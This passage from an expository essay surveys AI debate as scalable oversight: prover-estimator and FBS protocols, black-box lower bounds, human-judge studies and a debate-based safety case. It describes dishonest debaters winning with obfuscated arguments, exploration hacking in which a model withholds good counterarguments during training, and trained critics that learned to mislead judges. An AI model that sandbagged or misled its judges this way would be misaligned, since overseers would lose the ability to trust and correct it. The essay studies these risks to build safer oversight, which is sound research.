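People often disagree, so the researchers also wrote a version that treats a human judgment as a probability. At each step, Alice states how likely a randomly chosen person is to say yes. She and Bob then produce a random number together, which neither can rig, and use it to turn her probability into a yes or a no. Bob can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then puts that step's question to many people. Bob wins if their answers are too far from Alice's figure.

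In one example, someone asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice reviews the literature and leaves out one study, saying that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob stops her at that claim. The judge shows the study to human raters, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them agree that it has the flaw. Neither the judge nor the raters have to review the rest of the literature.

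This version works well only if small errors don't add up to a large one. It requires that when people's probability of saying yes shifts by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* × δ, for some modest number *K*. An average meets this requirement, but a rule based on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even doesn't, because changing one answer reverses the result. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*².

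A fixed number of judgments can still be large. With *K* = 1, the protocol as published puts the disputed question to raters nearly 20 million times. The honest side is then guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, though repeated debates can raise this. The researchers also checked the proof by computer in the language Lean, with different constants. A practical version could presumably use far fewer raters, but the theorem doesn't establish how few.

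The main limitation is that a complete argument must exist in a form people could check, and Alice must write all of it down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that writes software. The model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. Doubly-efficient debate therefore lacks a main attraction of the 2018 proposal, that most of a huge argument could stay unwritten.

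### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, goes back to splitting claims into smaller ones, but changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the mistake. He only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and it is up to Alice to show that his numbers are off. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small payment, which she is more likely to receive if Bob thinks her answer probable.
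2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The judge's program works out what these numbers imply for the larger claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
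5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debaters go through steps 2 to 4 again.
6. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last figure was from the person's answer.

In steps 4 and 6, whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten parts that must all be true. One part is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of zero and each part a probability of 90%, and says that exactly one part is false. These answers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4.

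She now has to pick a part and bet on the direction of Bob's error. Nine times out of ten the part is true, and his 90% was 10 points too low. One time in ten it is false, and his 90% was 90 points too high. Whichever way she bets, she breaks even on average, because her obfuscation has confused her as much as Bob. She can still count on only the payment in step 1, which she could also have earned by giving the right answer.

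A dishonest Bob can exploit the same arrangement. Suppose all ten parts are true, but he gives the whole claim a probability of zero and each part 90%. His error is 100 points on the whole claim but only 10 on any one part. If Alice splits one of those parts into ten, he can reduce his error to 1 point. An honest Alice still wins her bets, but wins very little.

The rules therefore need what the researchers call stability. Suppose that each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A split is stable, with sensitivity ρ (the Greek letter rho), if

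Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

however the errors are arranged. When ten parts must all be true, ρ is 10, which is as bad as it can be for ten parts. A conclusion that rests on a lot of overlapping evidence has a much lower ρ. To make up for the shrinking errors, the payments grow by a factor of ρ in each round.

Under these rules, an honest Alice comes out ahead on average against any Bob if she can split her claim in a stable way and knows the answers to the parts. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob using moderately more computing power than she does can keep her average payoff close to what her correct answers earn, even if her splits are unstable. Instability therefore makes debate less useful but not less safe, because Alice loses some cases where she is right but doesn't win cases where she is wrong.

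The researchers compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer usually can't point to a bug directly, but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If Alice supplies enough tests, the code is probably right even if Bob doubts each one. If her code has a bug that nobody can locate, Bob can give all her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is too low.

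The guarantee is limited in two ways. The bound on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. This factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few parts. The guarantee also covers Alice's average performance over many questions, not her performance on each one.

The conditions for honesty are strict too. With ρ = 4 and a depth of three splits, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right at least 95% of the time if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium. It also requires that questions without a stable split make up no more than about one in 25,600 of all questions, and the same limit applies separately to questions with parts that Alice can't answer.

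It may also be hard to find the Bob that the theorem describes. The proof builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a good Bob exists and isn't too large, but training has to find him. His strategy also depends on Alice's, so he has to adapt to her. The researchers recommend training Bob several times for each time they train Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has caught up.

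The first version of the proof defined stability in terms of how likely one part is to be true given the others, but the main theorem doesn't follow from that definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and a revised version appeared in July 2026. By October, they and Brown-Cohen had a simpler set of rules for the same class of problems.

### Checking papers at random

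Under the new rules, which Li and colleagues call FBS debate, Alice again splits her claim into parts, but now she also says which of them are true. She loses if her answers don't support the claim. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if its ρ is above an agreed limit. If he doesn't object, he picks one part at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it by splitting that part. After *d* splits, a person answers the question that remains, and Alice wins if her answer matches theirs.

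In the researchers' example, an AI agent doing social science writes a paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone has agreed to accept the assumption if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them (two-thirds) meet both conditions.

If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Bob doesn't know which ones, but if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false one.

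Now suppose Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption. A single false one among them would overturn the majority, so a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of exposing her. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive. The table shows how quickly ρ falls as the claimed majority grows:

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest that must be false if the claim is false | ρ | ρ³ |
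|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

In a simple vote, ρ is the second column's divisor applied to the first: 66/17, for example, is about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. For other kinds of argument, they define it through a small optimization problem. Give each part *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that

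∑ *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion

where the sum runs over the parts in that set. The smallest total weight that achieves this is ρ. Complexity theorists already had a name for this number, "fractional block sensitivity", and it is the same quantity that prover-estimator debate needs to be small.

The weights also determine how often Bob should pick each part. Suppose the assumption needs support from a majority of the papers and also depends on one key dataset being genuine. The dataset gets a weight of 1, because an error there would overturn the conclusion, and each of the 66 papers gets 1/17. The total is about 4.9, so Bob should pick the dataset about 20% of the time and spread the rest evenly over the papers. In general, if Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she is wrong about have a combined weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with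 probability at least 1/ρ.

After *d* splits, he still has at least a 1/ρ*ᵈ* chance of ending on a false answer. With ρ = 4 and three splits, this is 1 in 64. Searching the whole argument would mean checking *qᵈ* endpoints, or 99³ = 970,299 with 99 parts in each split. An honest Alice never loses under these rules, so the debate can be repeated and her answer rejected if she loses even once. Catching a false answer with 95% probability takes 191 debates.

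When every part has to be true, ρ equals *q* and the rules save nothing. In an obfuscated argument with 1,024 steps, built by splitting each claim in two ten times, Bob's chance is still 1 in 1,024. If the limit on ρ is low enough, the new rules stop Alice from winning with such an argument, because Bob can object that it is too sensitive. But they would also stop her if the argument were sound. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, where a computer checks every step, and debate only the fuzzier claims.

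FBS debate improves on prover-estimator debate in several ways. It works for each question, not just on average. Bob's best strategy is the same whatever Alice does, which should make training more stable. The rules state this strategy, so nobody has to discover it. Bob only needs to understand how the parts support the conclusion and then draw one at random, so he doesn't have to know anything about the subject. In the original idea of debate, by contrast, a debater exposes lies by knowing better. In simple cases like the vote among papers, an ordinary program could play Bob's role.

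Alice must still know the right answer to every part Bob might pick, and find a split with a low ρ at every level. Everyone must also agree on the rule for combining the parts. The rule is easy to state for a vote among papers, but harder to state for a question like whether a character in a story resents her brother. If Alice cites twelve hints and says ten of them point to resentment, a majority rule gives a comfortably low ρ of 2.5. But there may be no good reason to think a majority of hints settles the question, especially if several hints repeat one another.

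The proof also defines the person's answer at the end of a debate as correct. If people made random errors on 1% of these final questions, an honest Alice who had to win 191 debates would lose at least one about 85% of the time. The developer would then have to compare how often debaters lose, instead of rejecting an answer after one loss, and 1% is close to 1 in 64 (about 1.6%).

### What a black box rules out

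Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better while people remain a black box. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that reliably tells whether the argument is sound needs on the order of ρ*ᵈ* human judgments. This count includes both the judgments Bob predicts for himself and the questions the judge puts to people. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgments.

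The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, Alice's argument is sound. In the other, people would answer a few of the final questions differently, just enough to make her conclusion false. A checker who looks at only a few of the answers will probably miss all the ones that differ, and then can't tell the two worlds apart. This holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole argument and talk to Alice without limit. The proof assumes that the final questions are all different, because otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

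This doesn't contradict the doubly-efficient result, in which the judge checks a single step, because an honest Bob has already gone through the entire argument himself. If the argument is split three times, into 99 parts each time, he has gone through 970,299 endpoints.

The black box matters because theorists know much more powerful methods for computations they can inspect. A 1992 result showed that a single untrusted prover can convince an efficient judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, without an opponent. The method rewrites the computation as polynomials and asks for their values at points that don't correspond to any ordinary input. This can't work with people, because we can't ask them a question halfway between two ordinary questions. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgment as these methods require, but they hope some weaker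 assumption about people might still help.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explore assumptions of this sort in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate relies on two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and ask when a single model could prove its answer to a judge without an opponent. Earlier work showed that this is impossible for black-box computations in general, because if the outcome depends on every black-box answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

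The judge can check the model's work with few human judgments if the outcome stays the same whenever only a small fraction ε of the answers change. The model lists every question it would ask people, along with every answer. It first sends the judge a checksum, a short number calculated from the list, so that the judge can detect any later change to the list. The judge then asks to see a few entries, checks those answers with a person, and has the model prove that each question follows correctly from the earlier steps. In the version that needs the fewest human judgments, their number is proportional to 1/ε.

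The majority of 66 papers has this property, since up to 16 of the 99 answers could be wrong without changing the result. The condition is closely related to a low ρ, and Li and colleagues show that it implies a low ρ for a single split. But Chen and colleagues' method needs the whole computation laid out in advance, while FBS debate lets Alice decide how to split a claim when Bob picks it.

Chen and colleagues also consider a black box with a simple algebraic structure. Extending a database mathematically can give it this structure, and the judge then needs to look up only one value, so questions about records may not need an opponent. When the black box is a person, the case for avoiding debate depends on the same tolerance for error that makes debate itself practical.

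### How little the judge has to read

The work of supervision depends on how many debates there are and how long the judge spends reading in each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) measure the reading by counting the bits the judge has to inspect. They found that log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough for a computation of *s* steps. Bob's pointer to the step he disputes takes log₂ *s* bits, and the other three are the value Alice gave for that step and the two values it depends on.

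Their main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can settle in principle. For a question of *n* bits, the judge has to inspect only a number of bits proportional to log *n*. The proof starts with any debate that an efficient judge could decide. After the debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge then has to check only that step.

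No debate rules can reduce the number of bits the judge reads much further. Each bit the judge reads can send it to one of two places next, so after reading ℓ bits it can have reached only about 2^ℓ places. If the right answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose at random which places to read saves at most three bits.

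For a question of a million bits, the researchers put the minimum at about 20 bits. The theorem's upper limit depends on how much work the judge would otherwise have to do. If reaching a verdict took a trillion steps, the limit would be 43 bits, still a tiny fraction of the question's length.

These numbers count bits, each a single value in a formal calculation, and don't measure how long a person would need to read. The theorem assumes that both debaters know the judge's every step and have unlimited computing power, and it doesn't count how much they write. The researchers list as open problems whether the result holds when debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is a language model that nobody can inspect, or when the debate depends on human values. The theorem does show that the judge's limited attention need not stop long debates from working, as long as Bob can find where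 Alice went wrong.

### Whether debaters can learn to play well

All these proofs start from a problem that is hard to compute, which Lechner and colleagues think is the wrong place to start. Complexity theory describes the hardest cases of a problem, and there's little reason to expect even a very advanced AI to solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. Such an AI would still be a physical computer, and theorists generally believe that ordinary or quantum computers can efficiently simulate any physical computer.

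When an AI does seem to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that come up in practice. Lechner and colleagues think AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeds because it has learned about the proteins that nature produces, not because it can handle every conceivable one. They conclude that theorists should ask what debaters can learn from a judge's verdicts, as well as what the best possible debater could prove.

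One of their examples shows that the two questions can have different answers. Alice and Bob debate the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. Each time, Alice proposes an answer and offers one of two arguments for it. If she offers the sound argument, the judge gives the correct verdict whatever Bob replies, but if she offers the other, the judge accepts whatever Bob says. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, so she guesses, keeps whatever wins, and tries something else when she loses.

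If Bob always contradicts her, she loses 1.5 times on average before finding the right answer and the sound argument. But if he always agrees with her and she starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, as she does one time in four, she wins and keeps giving the wrong answer forever.

The usual standard considers only the worst case, in which Alice is right and has the sound argument, so Bob loses whatever he does. By that standard, an agreeable Bob is as good as any other. Lechner and colleagues propose judging Bob by how many more debates he loses than he had to, and an agreeable Bob does badly on this measure. They prove that if both debaters do well on it, Alice gives few wrong answers.

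Their criticism applies most directly to the 2018 theorem, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate is already limited to problems the honest side can solve, and prover-estimator debate compares Bob's computing power with Alice's and averages over the questions that come up. But the newer proofs don't show that training will find the winning strategy either. This is a serious gap in prover-estimator debate, because the only known way to construct Bob's strategy requires the right answers. In FBS debate, Bob's strategy is known, but Alice still has to learn what people would say about every part of her argument.

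### Trials with real models

The debates of Khan, Michael and Kenton took some inspiration from the theory but used much simpler rules.

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs at DeepMind come closer to prover-estimator debate in that they gave the two sides different jobs, as that protocol's designers recommend for experiments. Alice's instructions were to write a solution that could survive an opponent looking for any error or omission, and to make it easy to follow for a judge who might be less capable. Her opponent, Bob, did not give probabilities as an estimator would. The format also resembles doubly-efficient debate, but the judge read the whole solution instead of one disputed step.

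Guan and Hou's unsuccessful experiment did use an estimator. Li and colleagues also point to the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model, in which one model criticized a proof and another criticized that criticism. This is a kind of debate, but it has none of the checks on sensitivity that Li and colleagues' proof depends on.

A closer test of prover-estimator debate would need Bob to assign probabilities to the parts of an argument. Its designers suggest getting these from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words "true" and "false", or from asking it the same question many times. The test would also have to measure how often models can support a correct answer with a low-ρ argument. The theory papers give examples of such arguments but don't measure how common they are.

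## What a failure would say about debate and about human reasoning

Christiano expected debates with several rounds to handle hard reading questions, and thought a failure would be significant news about debate and about human reasoning. Those are separate conclusions, and a failed experiment doesn't establish either by itself, because every experiment tests particular rules, debaters, judges and questions together. When judges do no better than they would have without the debate, any of these could be the cause.

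### Other explanations

A failure has at least five possible causes besides debate itself, and each calls for a different follow-up:

| Possible cause | What the transcripts would show | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few rounds | The debate ends before anyone has answered the decisive point | Continue the same debates and see whether verdicts improve |
| Weak debaters | The honest side leaves out evidence that would have settled the question | Have stronger debaters argue both sides |
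| Poor rules | The dishonest side wins by evading questions or shifting its meaning | Change one rule and keep the people and questions |
| A careless judge | The decisive argument is there, but the judge overlooks it | Give the same transcripts to better-trained judges |
| An ill-posed question | People who know all the material disagree about the answer | Have several experts answer independently beforehand |

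People replying to Bowman's announcement of the one-round study offered several of these explanations for its result. Barnes guessed that the debates weren't deep enough. A commenter wondered whether a question with good arguments for two answers was a bad question. Bowman answered that one of the two arguments was usually quite misleading, and that people who read the stories without a time limit got about 90% of the questions right. Bad questions therefore probably don't explain most of the errors. But we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the debates were too shallow or the judges too hurried.

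Better judges can reduce the error rate without any change to the debates. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training a model to judge debates about hidden stories, in which each side wrote one argument. On 500 new questions, with results pooled over debaters of several strengths, training raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second model, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the judge hadn't just learned to guess from the wording of the questions. Anyone who had tested only the untrained judge would have blamed debate for some of the judge's errors.

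In the same experiments, the judge was much less accurate when one debater was much stronger than the other. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expected unskilled debaters to be a problem even when they are evenly matched. The outcome of one debate is evidence about the arguments nobody made only if the debaters are good at predicting which arguments will win. If they aren't, answers get worse because nobody thinks of the important points.

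A capable model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers at UK AISI call exploration hacking. The debater avoids certain good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them. This could look exactly like weak debating, and more practice wouldn't fix it.

### How strong the test was

How far a failure should change our minds depends on how likely the experiment was to fail even if debate works. Suppose that we start by giving a 70% chance that debate works for questions of some kind. If it doesn't work, the experiment will show no benefit 95% of the time. Let *m* be the chance that the experiment shows no benefit although debate does work. By Bayes' rule, the probability that debate works, given a null result, is

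0.7*m* / (0.7*m* + 0.3 × 0.95)

The answer changes a great deal with *m*:

| Chance that working debate fails the test | Probability that debate works, after a failure | Probability that debate works, after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.98 |

A failure on the weakest test barely changes our confidence in debate, while a failure on the strongest test lowers it from 70% to 20%. The one-round study belongs near the top of the table because it allowed no replies, so Bowman was about right to change his mind only very slightly. The significant update Christiano had in mind would be justified only by failure on a test near the bottom row, with skilled debaters, practiced judges and as many rounds as the dispute requires.

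Several weak tests can together change our confidence that debate works. Five independent failures, each with an 80% chance of happening even if it does, would lower that confidence from 70% to 50%. But the two 2022 studies weren't independent. They used the same dataset, the second built on opening arguments from the first, and judges in both could skim the stories under a time limit. If one of these features caused the first failure, it probably contributed to the second.

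A study can also miss a real benefit from debate because its sample is too small. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after 154 debates and 74% of the time after 96 consultancies. If those are the true rates and the verdicts are independent, a study of this size would miss the ten-point difference slightly more than half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 257 sessions of each kind. At two person-hours per debate, the debates alone would take more than 500 person-hours.

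Christiano welcomed the first null result for a related reason. In his reply to Bowman, he wrote that debate research lacked good tasks that call for more sophisticated rules. If one round of debate solves a task, researchers can't use it to test whether more complicated debates are ever needed. For that, they need a task on which one round fails but careful readers can find the answer, so that better rules could improve the result. He thought it a shame that researchers don't normally publish early negative results.

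The last column of the table assumes that debate would pass the test only 5% of the time if it didn't work. That figure is too low for debates about hidden stories, where judges can benefit from the quotations even if neither side exposes a bad argument. Suppose debate would pass such a test 90% of the time if it exposed bad arguments and 50% of the time if it didn't. A success would then raise our estimate from 70% to only 81%.

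Irving has made a similar complaint about the experiments that followed the work on obfuscated arguments, whether or not they used debate. He considers them "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". An experiment can't show that judges wouldn't be misled by an obfuscated argument if it never gives a dishonest debater the chance to build one. Irving hopes for more studies with human participants and for datasets designed to reveal the problem.

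### Three claims about reasoning

Even if a strong test failed and the experimenters had ruled out the other explanations, we'd still have to ask what the failure said about people. Debate depends on three claims about human reasoning:

- People can recognize a good step in an argument when they see it.
- Hard judgments can be broken into steps of that kind.
- Experts can state the reasons for what they believe.

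People might be good at recognizing sound steps and still be unable to judge a long argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on 30 steps and a judge is right about each one 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge gets all 30 right only 55% of the time. Debate is supposed to help by narrowing the dispute to one step, which the judge would get right 98% of the time. But someone has to find 30 steps that settle the question, and the opponent has to know which one to attack.

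Experimenters could test the claims separately, since an overall accuracy figure mixes them together. They could show judges single steps from debates, using steps for which the experimenters already know the answer, and measure how often the judges are right. They could ask experts to write out a full argument for a conclusion and have other experts check whether it holds together. They could also record how sure the honest debater is before the debate, then see how much of that confidence the debater can justify.

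### Recognizing a good argument

Psychologists have studied what happens when one member of a group has a correct argument and the others don't. They often use the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In one version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants decide which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

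Most people choose the A, often along with the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave college students a version of the task. Only 9% of those working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

If 9% of students can solve the puzzle alone, between 38% and 43% of groups that size should include at least one who can. The groups did much better than that, so some of them must have worked out the answer through discussion. They can't have just followed the majority, since most members would have started out wrong.

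*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested whether groups follow whoever sounds most confident. Individuals read an argument against their own answer, with nothing in it to convey confidence. Many people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, and hardly anyone switched from right to wrong. Debate needs judges to respond to arguments in much the same way.

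These puzzles are unusually favorable, though. Laughlin and Ellis, two psychologists who studied how groups solve mathematics problems, argued in 1986 that a correct member can reliably win over the others only if the group agrees on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic or logic, and has enough information to apply it. The members who are wrong must also be able to recognize the right answer when they see it, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

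The selection task meets all of these conditions, and one sentence about the 7 card is enough to settle it. Nobody in Moshman and Geil's groups was rewarded for defending a wrong answer, either. In a debate about a hidden story, the judge doesn't get all the information, while in a debate about physics, the judge gets the information but may not understand it well enough. When Carro's groups discussed unfamiliar technology after a debate, the discussion didn't help them, perhaps because nobody in the group could demonstrate which facts were true.

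The studies therefore support the claim that people recognize good steps, at least when the steps are short and everyone accepts the same rules. It would be a surprising finding about human reasoning if a debate failed on questions whose answers can be demonstrated in such steps, and much less surprising if it failed on other questions.

Irving and Askell thought the result might depend on the judge. Debate would remove a judge's bias if the judge is willing to correct it once someone points it out. But if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, a debater could win by confirming it. They suggested that debate makes judges above some threshold of ability better and those below it worse, though they called the threshold an intuition that could be wrong.

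If they are right, a failed study with one set of judges may show only that those judges were below the threshold. Irving and Askell proposed studying debate with people in every role, because the language models of 2019 weren't good enough to debate realistic questions. They wanted social scientists to design these experiments, since most AI safety researchers had no training in how people reason.

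### Judgments without stated reasons

Barnes's debates about a short story point to a different weakness. She had people argue over questions that required interpretation, such as whether the text implied something it never stated. In a comment under Bowman's 2022 post, she wrote that her team had concluded debate probably wouldn't work reliably for such questions, mainly because the debaters didn't really know why they believed what they did.

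A reader starts a story with expectations about what similar stories usually mean. Word choice, style and many other details then gradually shift the reader's opinion. Barnes pointed out that debate can't really justify the initial expectations. A debater who is asked for reasons may offer a quotation that sounds relevant but played little part in the judgment. When the opponent shows that the quotation is weak, the debater loses the exchange even though the judgment was sound.

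The evidence may also consist of many weak hints. Suppose that ten passages each seem twice as likely to appear if a character resents her brother as they would if she doesn't. If the hints are independent, together they favor resentment by 1,024 to 1. If all ten repeat the same hint, they favor it by only 2 to 1. A judge who started out 50% confident that she resents him and read only one passage would end up 67% confident in either case.

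To win this debate, an honest debater has to claim that there are ten hints and that they add to one another, as Barnes suggested, because defending any single passage isn't enough. The debater also needs a decent estimate of how much evidence each hint provides. The two sides will then disagree about whether the hints are independent, which depends on how authors write and how people behave. The story may contain nothing that either side can quote on that question.

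Barnes didn't think this was what went wrong in the 2022 study. Later results suggest she was right, at least for most of the questions. In Khan's debates, only about 3% of human verdicts were wrong in cases where the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. But QuALITY's questions were designed to have clear answers. Questions about tone or unstated motives could produce far more failures of this kind.

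The same thing could happen with language models, which learn from patterns in text. A model may correctly predict that a research project will fail, based on its resemblance to thousands of others that did, without having a short argument that shows why. UK AISI's researchers give this as one reason training by debate might take too long, since knowledge based on rules of thumb could be hard to turn into step-by-step arguments.

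If honest debaters keep losing because they can't state their reasons, more rounds won't help much, since each round requires them to state more reasons. These losses would count against debate as a way of getting knowledge out of experts or models, but they wouldn't mean that people are bad at evaluating arguments.

### Arguments selected to persuade

Critics of debate argue that people can recognize good arguments only until someone searches hard enough for bad ones that look good. A judge's rating of an argument equals its real quality plus some error. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve centered on zero with a variance of 1, an argument rated 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the errors instead have ten times the variance of the quality, an argument rated 11 has an expected quality of only 1.

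In this simple case, a higher rating still means a better argument on average. In practice, though, some kinds of argument probably mislead people far more than others, and a search for the highest rating will tend to find them. A model that tries millions of arguments during training will very likely find some of these, even though a persuader who tries ten may never do so.

The critics also question the comparison with Go. Programs can learn Go by playing themselves because everyone agrees on how to score the final board, and the hard part is searching through the possible moves. In a debate, the judge's reaction is the score, so if some sequence of words reliably produces the wrong reaction, the search will favor those words.

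Both sides of this dispute can use Mercier and Sperber's account of reasoning. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people evolved to reason mainly to justify themselves, persuade others and evaluate what others tell them. That would explain why people do poorly on the selection task when alone but well in groups, and it makes debate look like a natural use of human abilities. But if listeners' defenses developed against persuasion by other people, there's no reason to expect them to work against a much better persuader.

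The honest debater can also search for the judge's weaknesses, so debate can still work when the judge has many, as long as the honest side can usually point them out. The evidence is mixed. More persuasive debaters made Khan's model judge more accurate, but the critics that Google DeepMind trained in 2026 learned to mislead their judge.

In the studies with human judges, the debaters were people or models that hadn't been trained to win debates. Good results with those debaters don't show how people would do against a model that had practiced on human judges. If people did lose to such a model, that wouldn't show that they judge everyday arguments poorly.

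In August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns stating a belief while the other showed how strongly he disagreed by the height of his hand. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors" (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving signaled strong disagreement.

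People who start this far apart may still disagree after seeing the same experiment. Suppose one person gives debate a 10% chance of working and another gives it 90%. A failure on the strongest test in the table above would move them to about 1% and 49%. A failure on the weakest test would move them to 9% and 88%, leaving them almost as far apart as before. A success on reading questions might not resolve their disagreement either, because someone with Yudkowsky's view can accept that debate works with today's models and still expect it to fail with far more capable ones.

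### Failing in a draw

How a debate fails matters as well as how often. Bowman wrote in 2022 that his group was "pretty resigned" to debate missing the right answer in some nontrivial cases. The group wanted to know whether, at least, "every outcome is either correct or a draw". A supervisor can set a drawn question aside or look for another way to answer it.

In his 2023 talk, Bowman described how a judge could put this into practice. Even if one debater is clearer, more cooperative and better at answering objections, the judge should stay at 50-50 unless that debater has made a complete case. Requiring a complete case protects the judge, and so does having an opponent who attacks it. Bowman wanted both protections so that the method wouldn't depend on people never making a mistake when they check an argument.

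Anthropic's researchers adopted the same rule, partly in response to obfuscated arguments. Under it, if neither side can make its case clear, the judge doesn't have to choose between two arguments too large to check. The researchers accepted that some questions would take enormous resources to resolve and that others might never be resolved.

So far, draws have caught only some of the errors. The error rate among the more confident verdicts was still about 6% for Khan's judges and 25% for Carro's. Bowman said that after months of practice, the judges in the human debates at New York University were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions, and he saw no easy way to fix this.

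A draw can also mean either that the debaters agree or that the judge is confused. Irving and Askell expected strong debaters to tie often if honesty is the winning strategy, because a debater who disputes a true statement will lose. In that case both debaters give the same answer. But a dishonest debater who expects to lose has a reason to confuse the judge. If rewards depend on the judge's confidence, a 50-50 verdict is better for that debater than a clear defeat.

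If debates failed only by ending in draws, we would learn that debate can settle only some questions. The most worrying result would be many confident errors that remained after judges had trained for a long time. Bowman raised the possibility in his talk that there may be topics or kinds of argument on which people keep making the same mistake no matter how often someone corrects them. He didn't think there was good evidence about how common these blind spots are.

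### What depends on the answer

A developer might one day rely on debate to argue that an AI system is safe to use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched such an argument, called a safety case. They imagine an AI company that uses a model for its own research. The model spends about 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, on work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center.

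The safety case requires a low error rate and a setting in which occasional errors do no unacceptable harm. It also requires training to have brought the debaters close to their best possible play, because the rules are meant to keep errors rare only among debaters who play that well. Finally, debate training must continue while the system is in use so that the error rate doesn't rise.

A failed debate undermines different parts of the safety case depending on why it failed. If the debaters were weak or holding back, training hadn't brought them close to their best play. If honest debaters played well and judges still chose wrongly, the rules don't reward correct answers, and more training could make things worse. If the honest side knew the answer but couldn't put its reasons into steps, training might take far too long to reach good play, even if good play exists. If the question had no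 clear answer, the failure is little evidence against any part of the safety case, though the developer would have to keep the system from working on such questions. Buhl and her coauthors already exclude questions that involve value judgments.

Human blind spots also affect the final check on each paper. The company would run several debates about whether the paper is sound, and use it only if it passed every one. Suppose an unsound paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate. If the debates were independent, its chance of passing ten would be about one in ten million, while a sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would have about a 60% chance of passing all ten. But if the paper contains a mistake that people systematically overlook, it could be as likely to pass all ten debates as to pass one.

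Buhl and colleagues say nobody can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. Making one would still require a way to show that a model isn't holding back, rules that defeat obfuscated arguments, and evidence that human judgments reliably reward correct answers. They also suggest combining debate with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behavior or studies of its internal workings. A developer who did this would lose less if debate failed.

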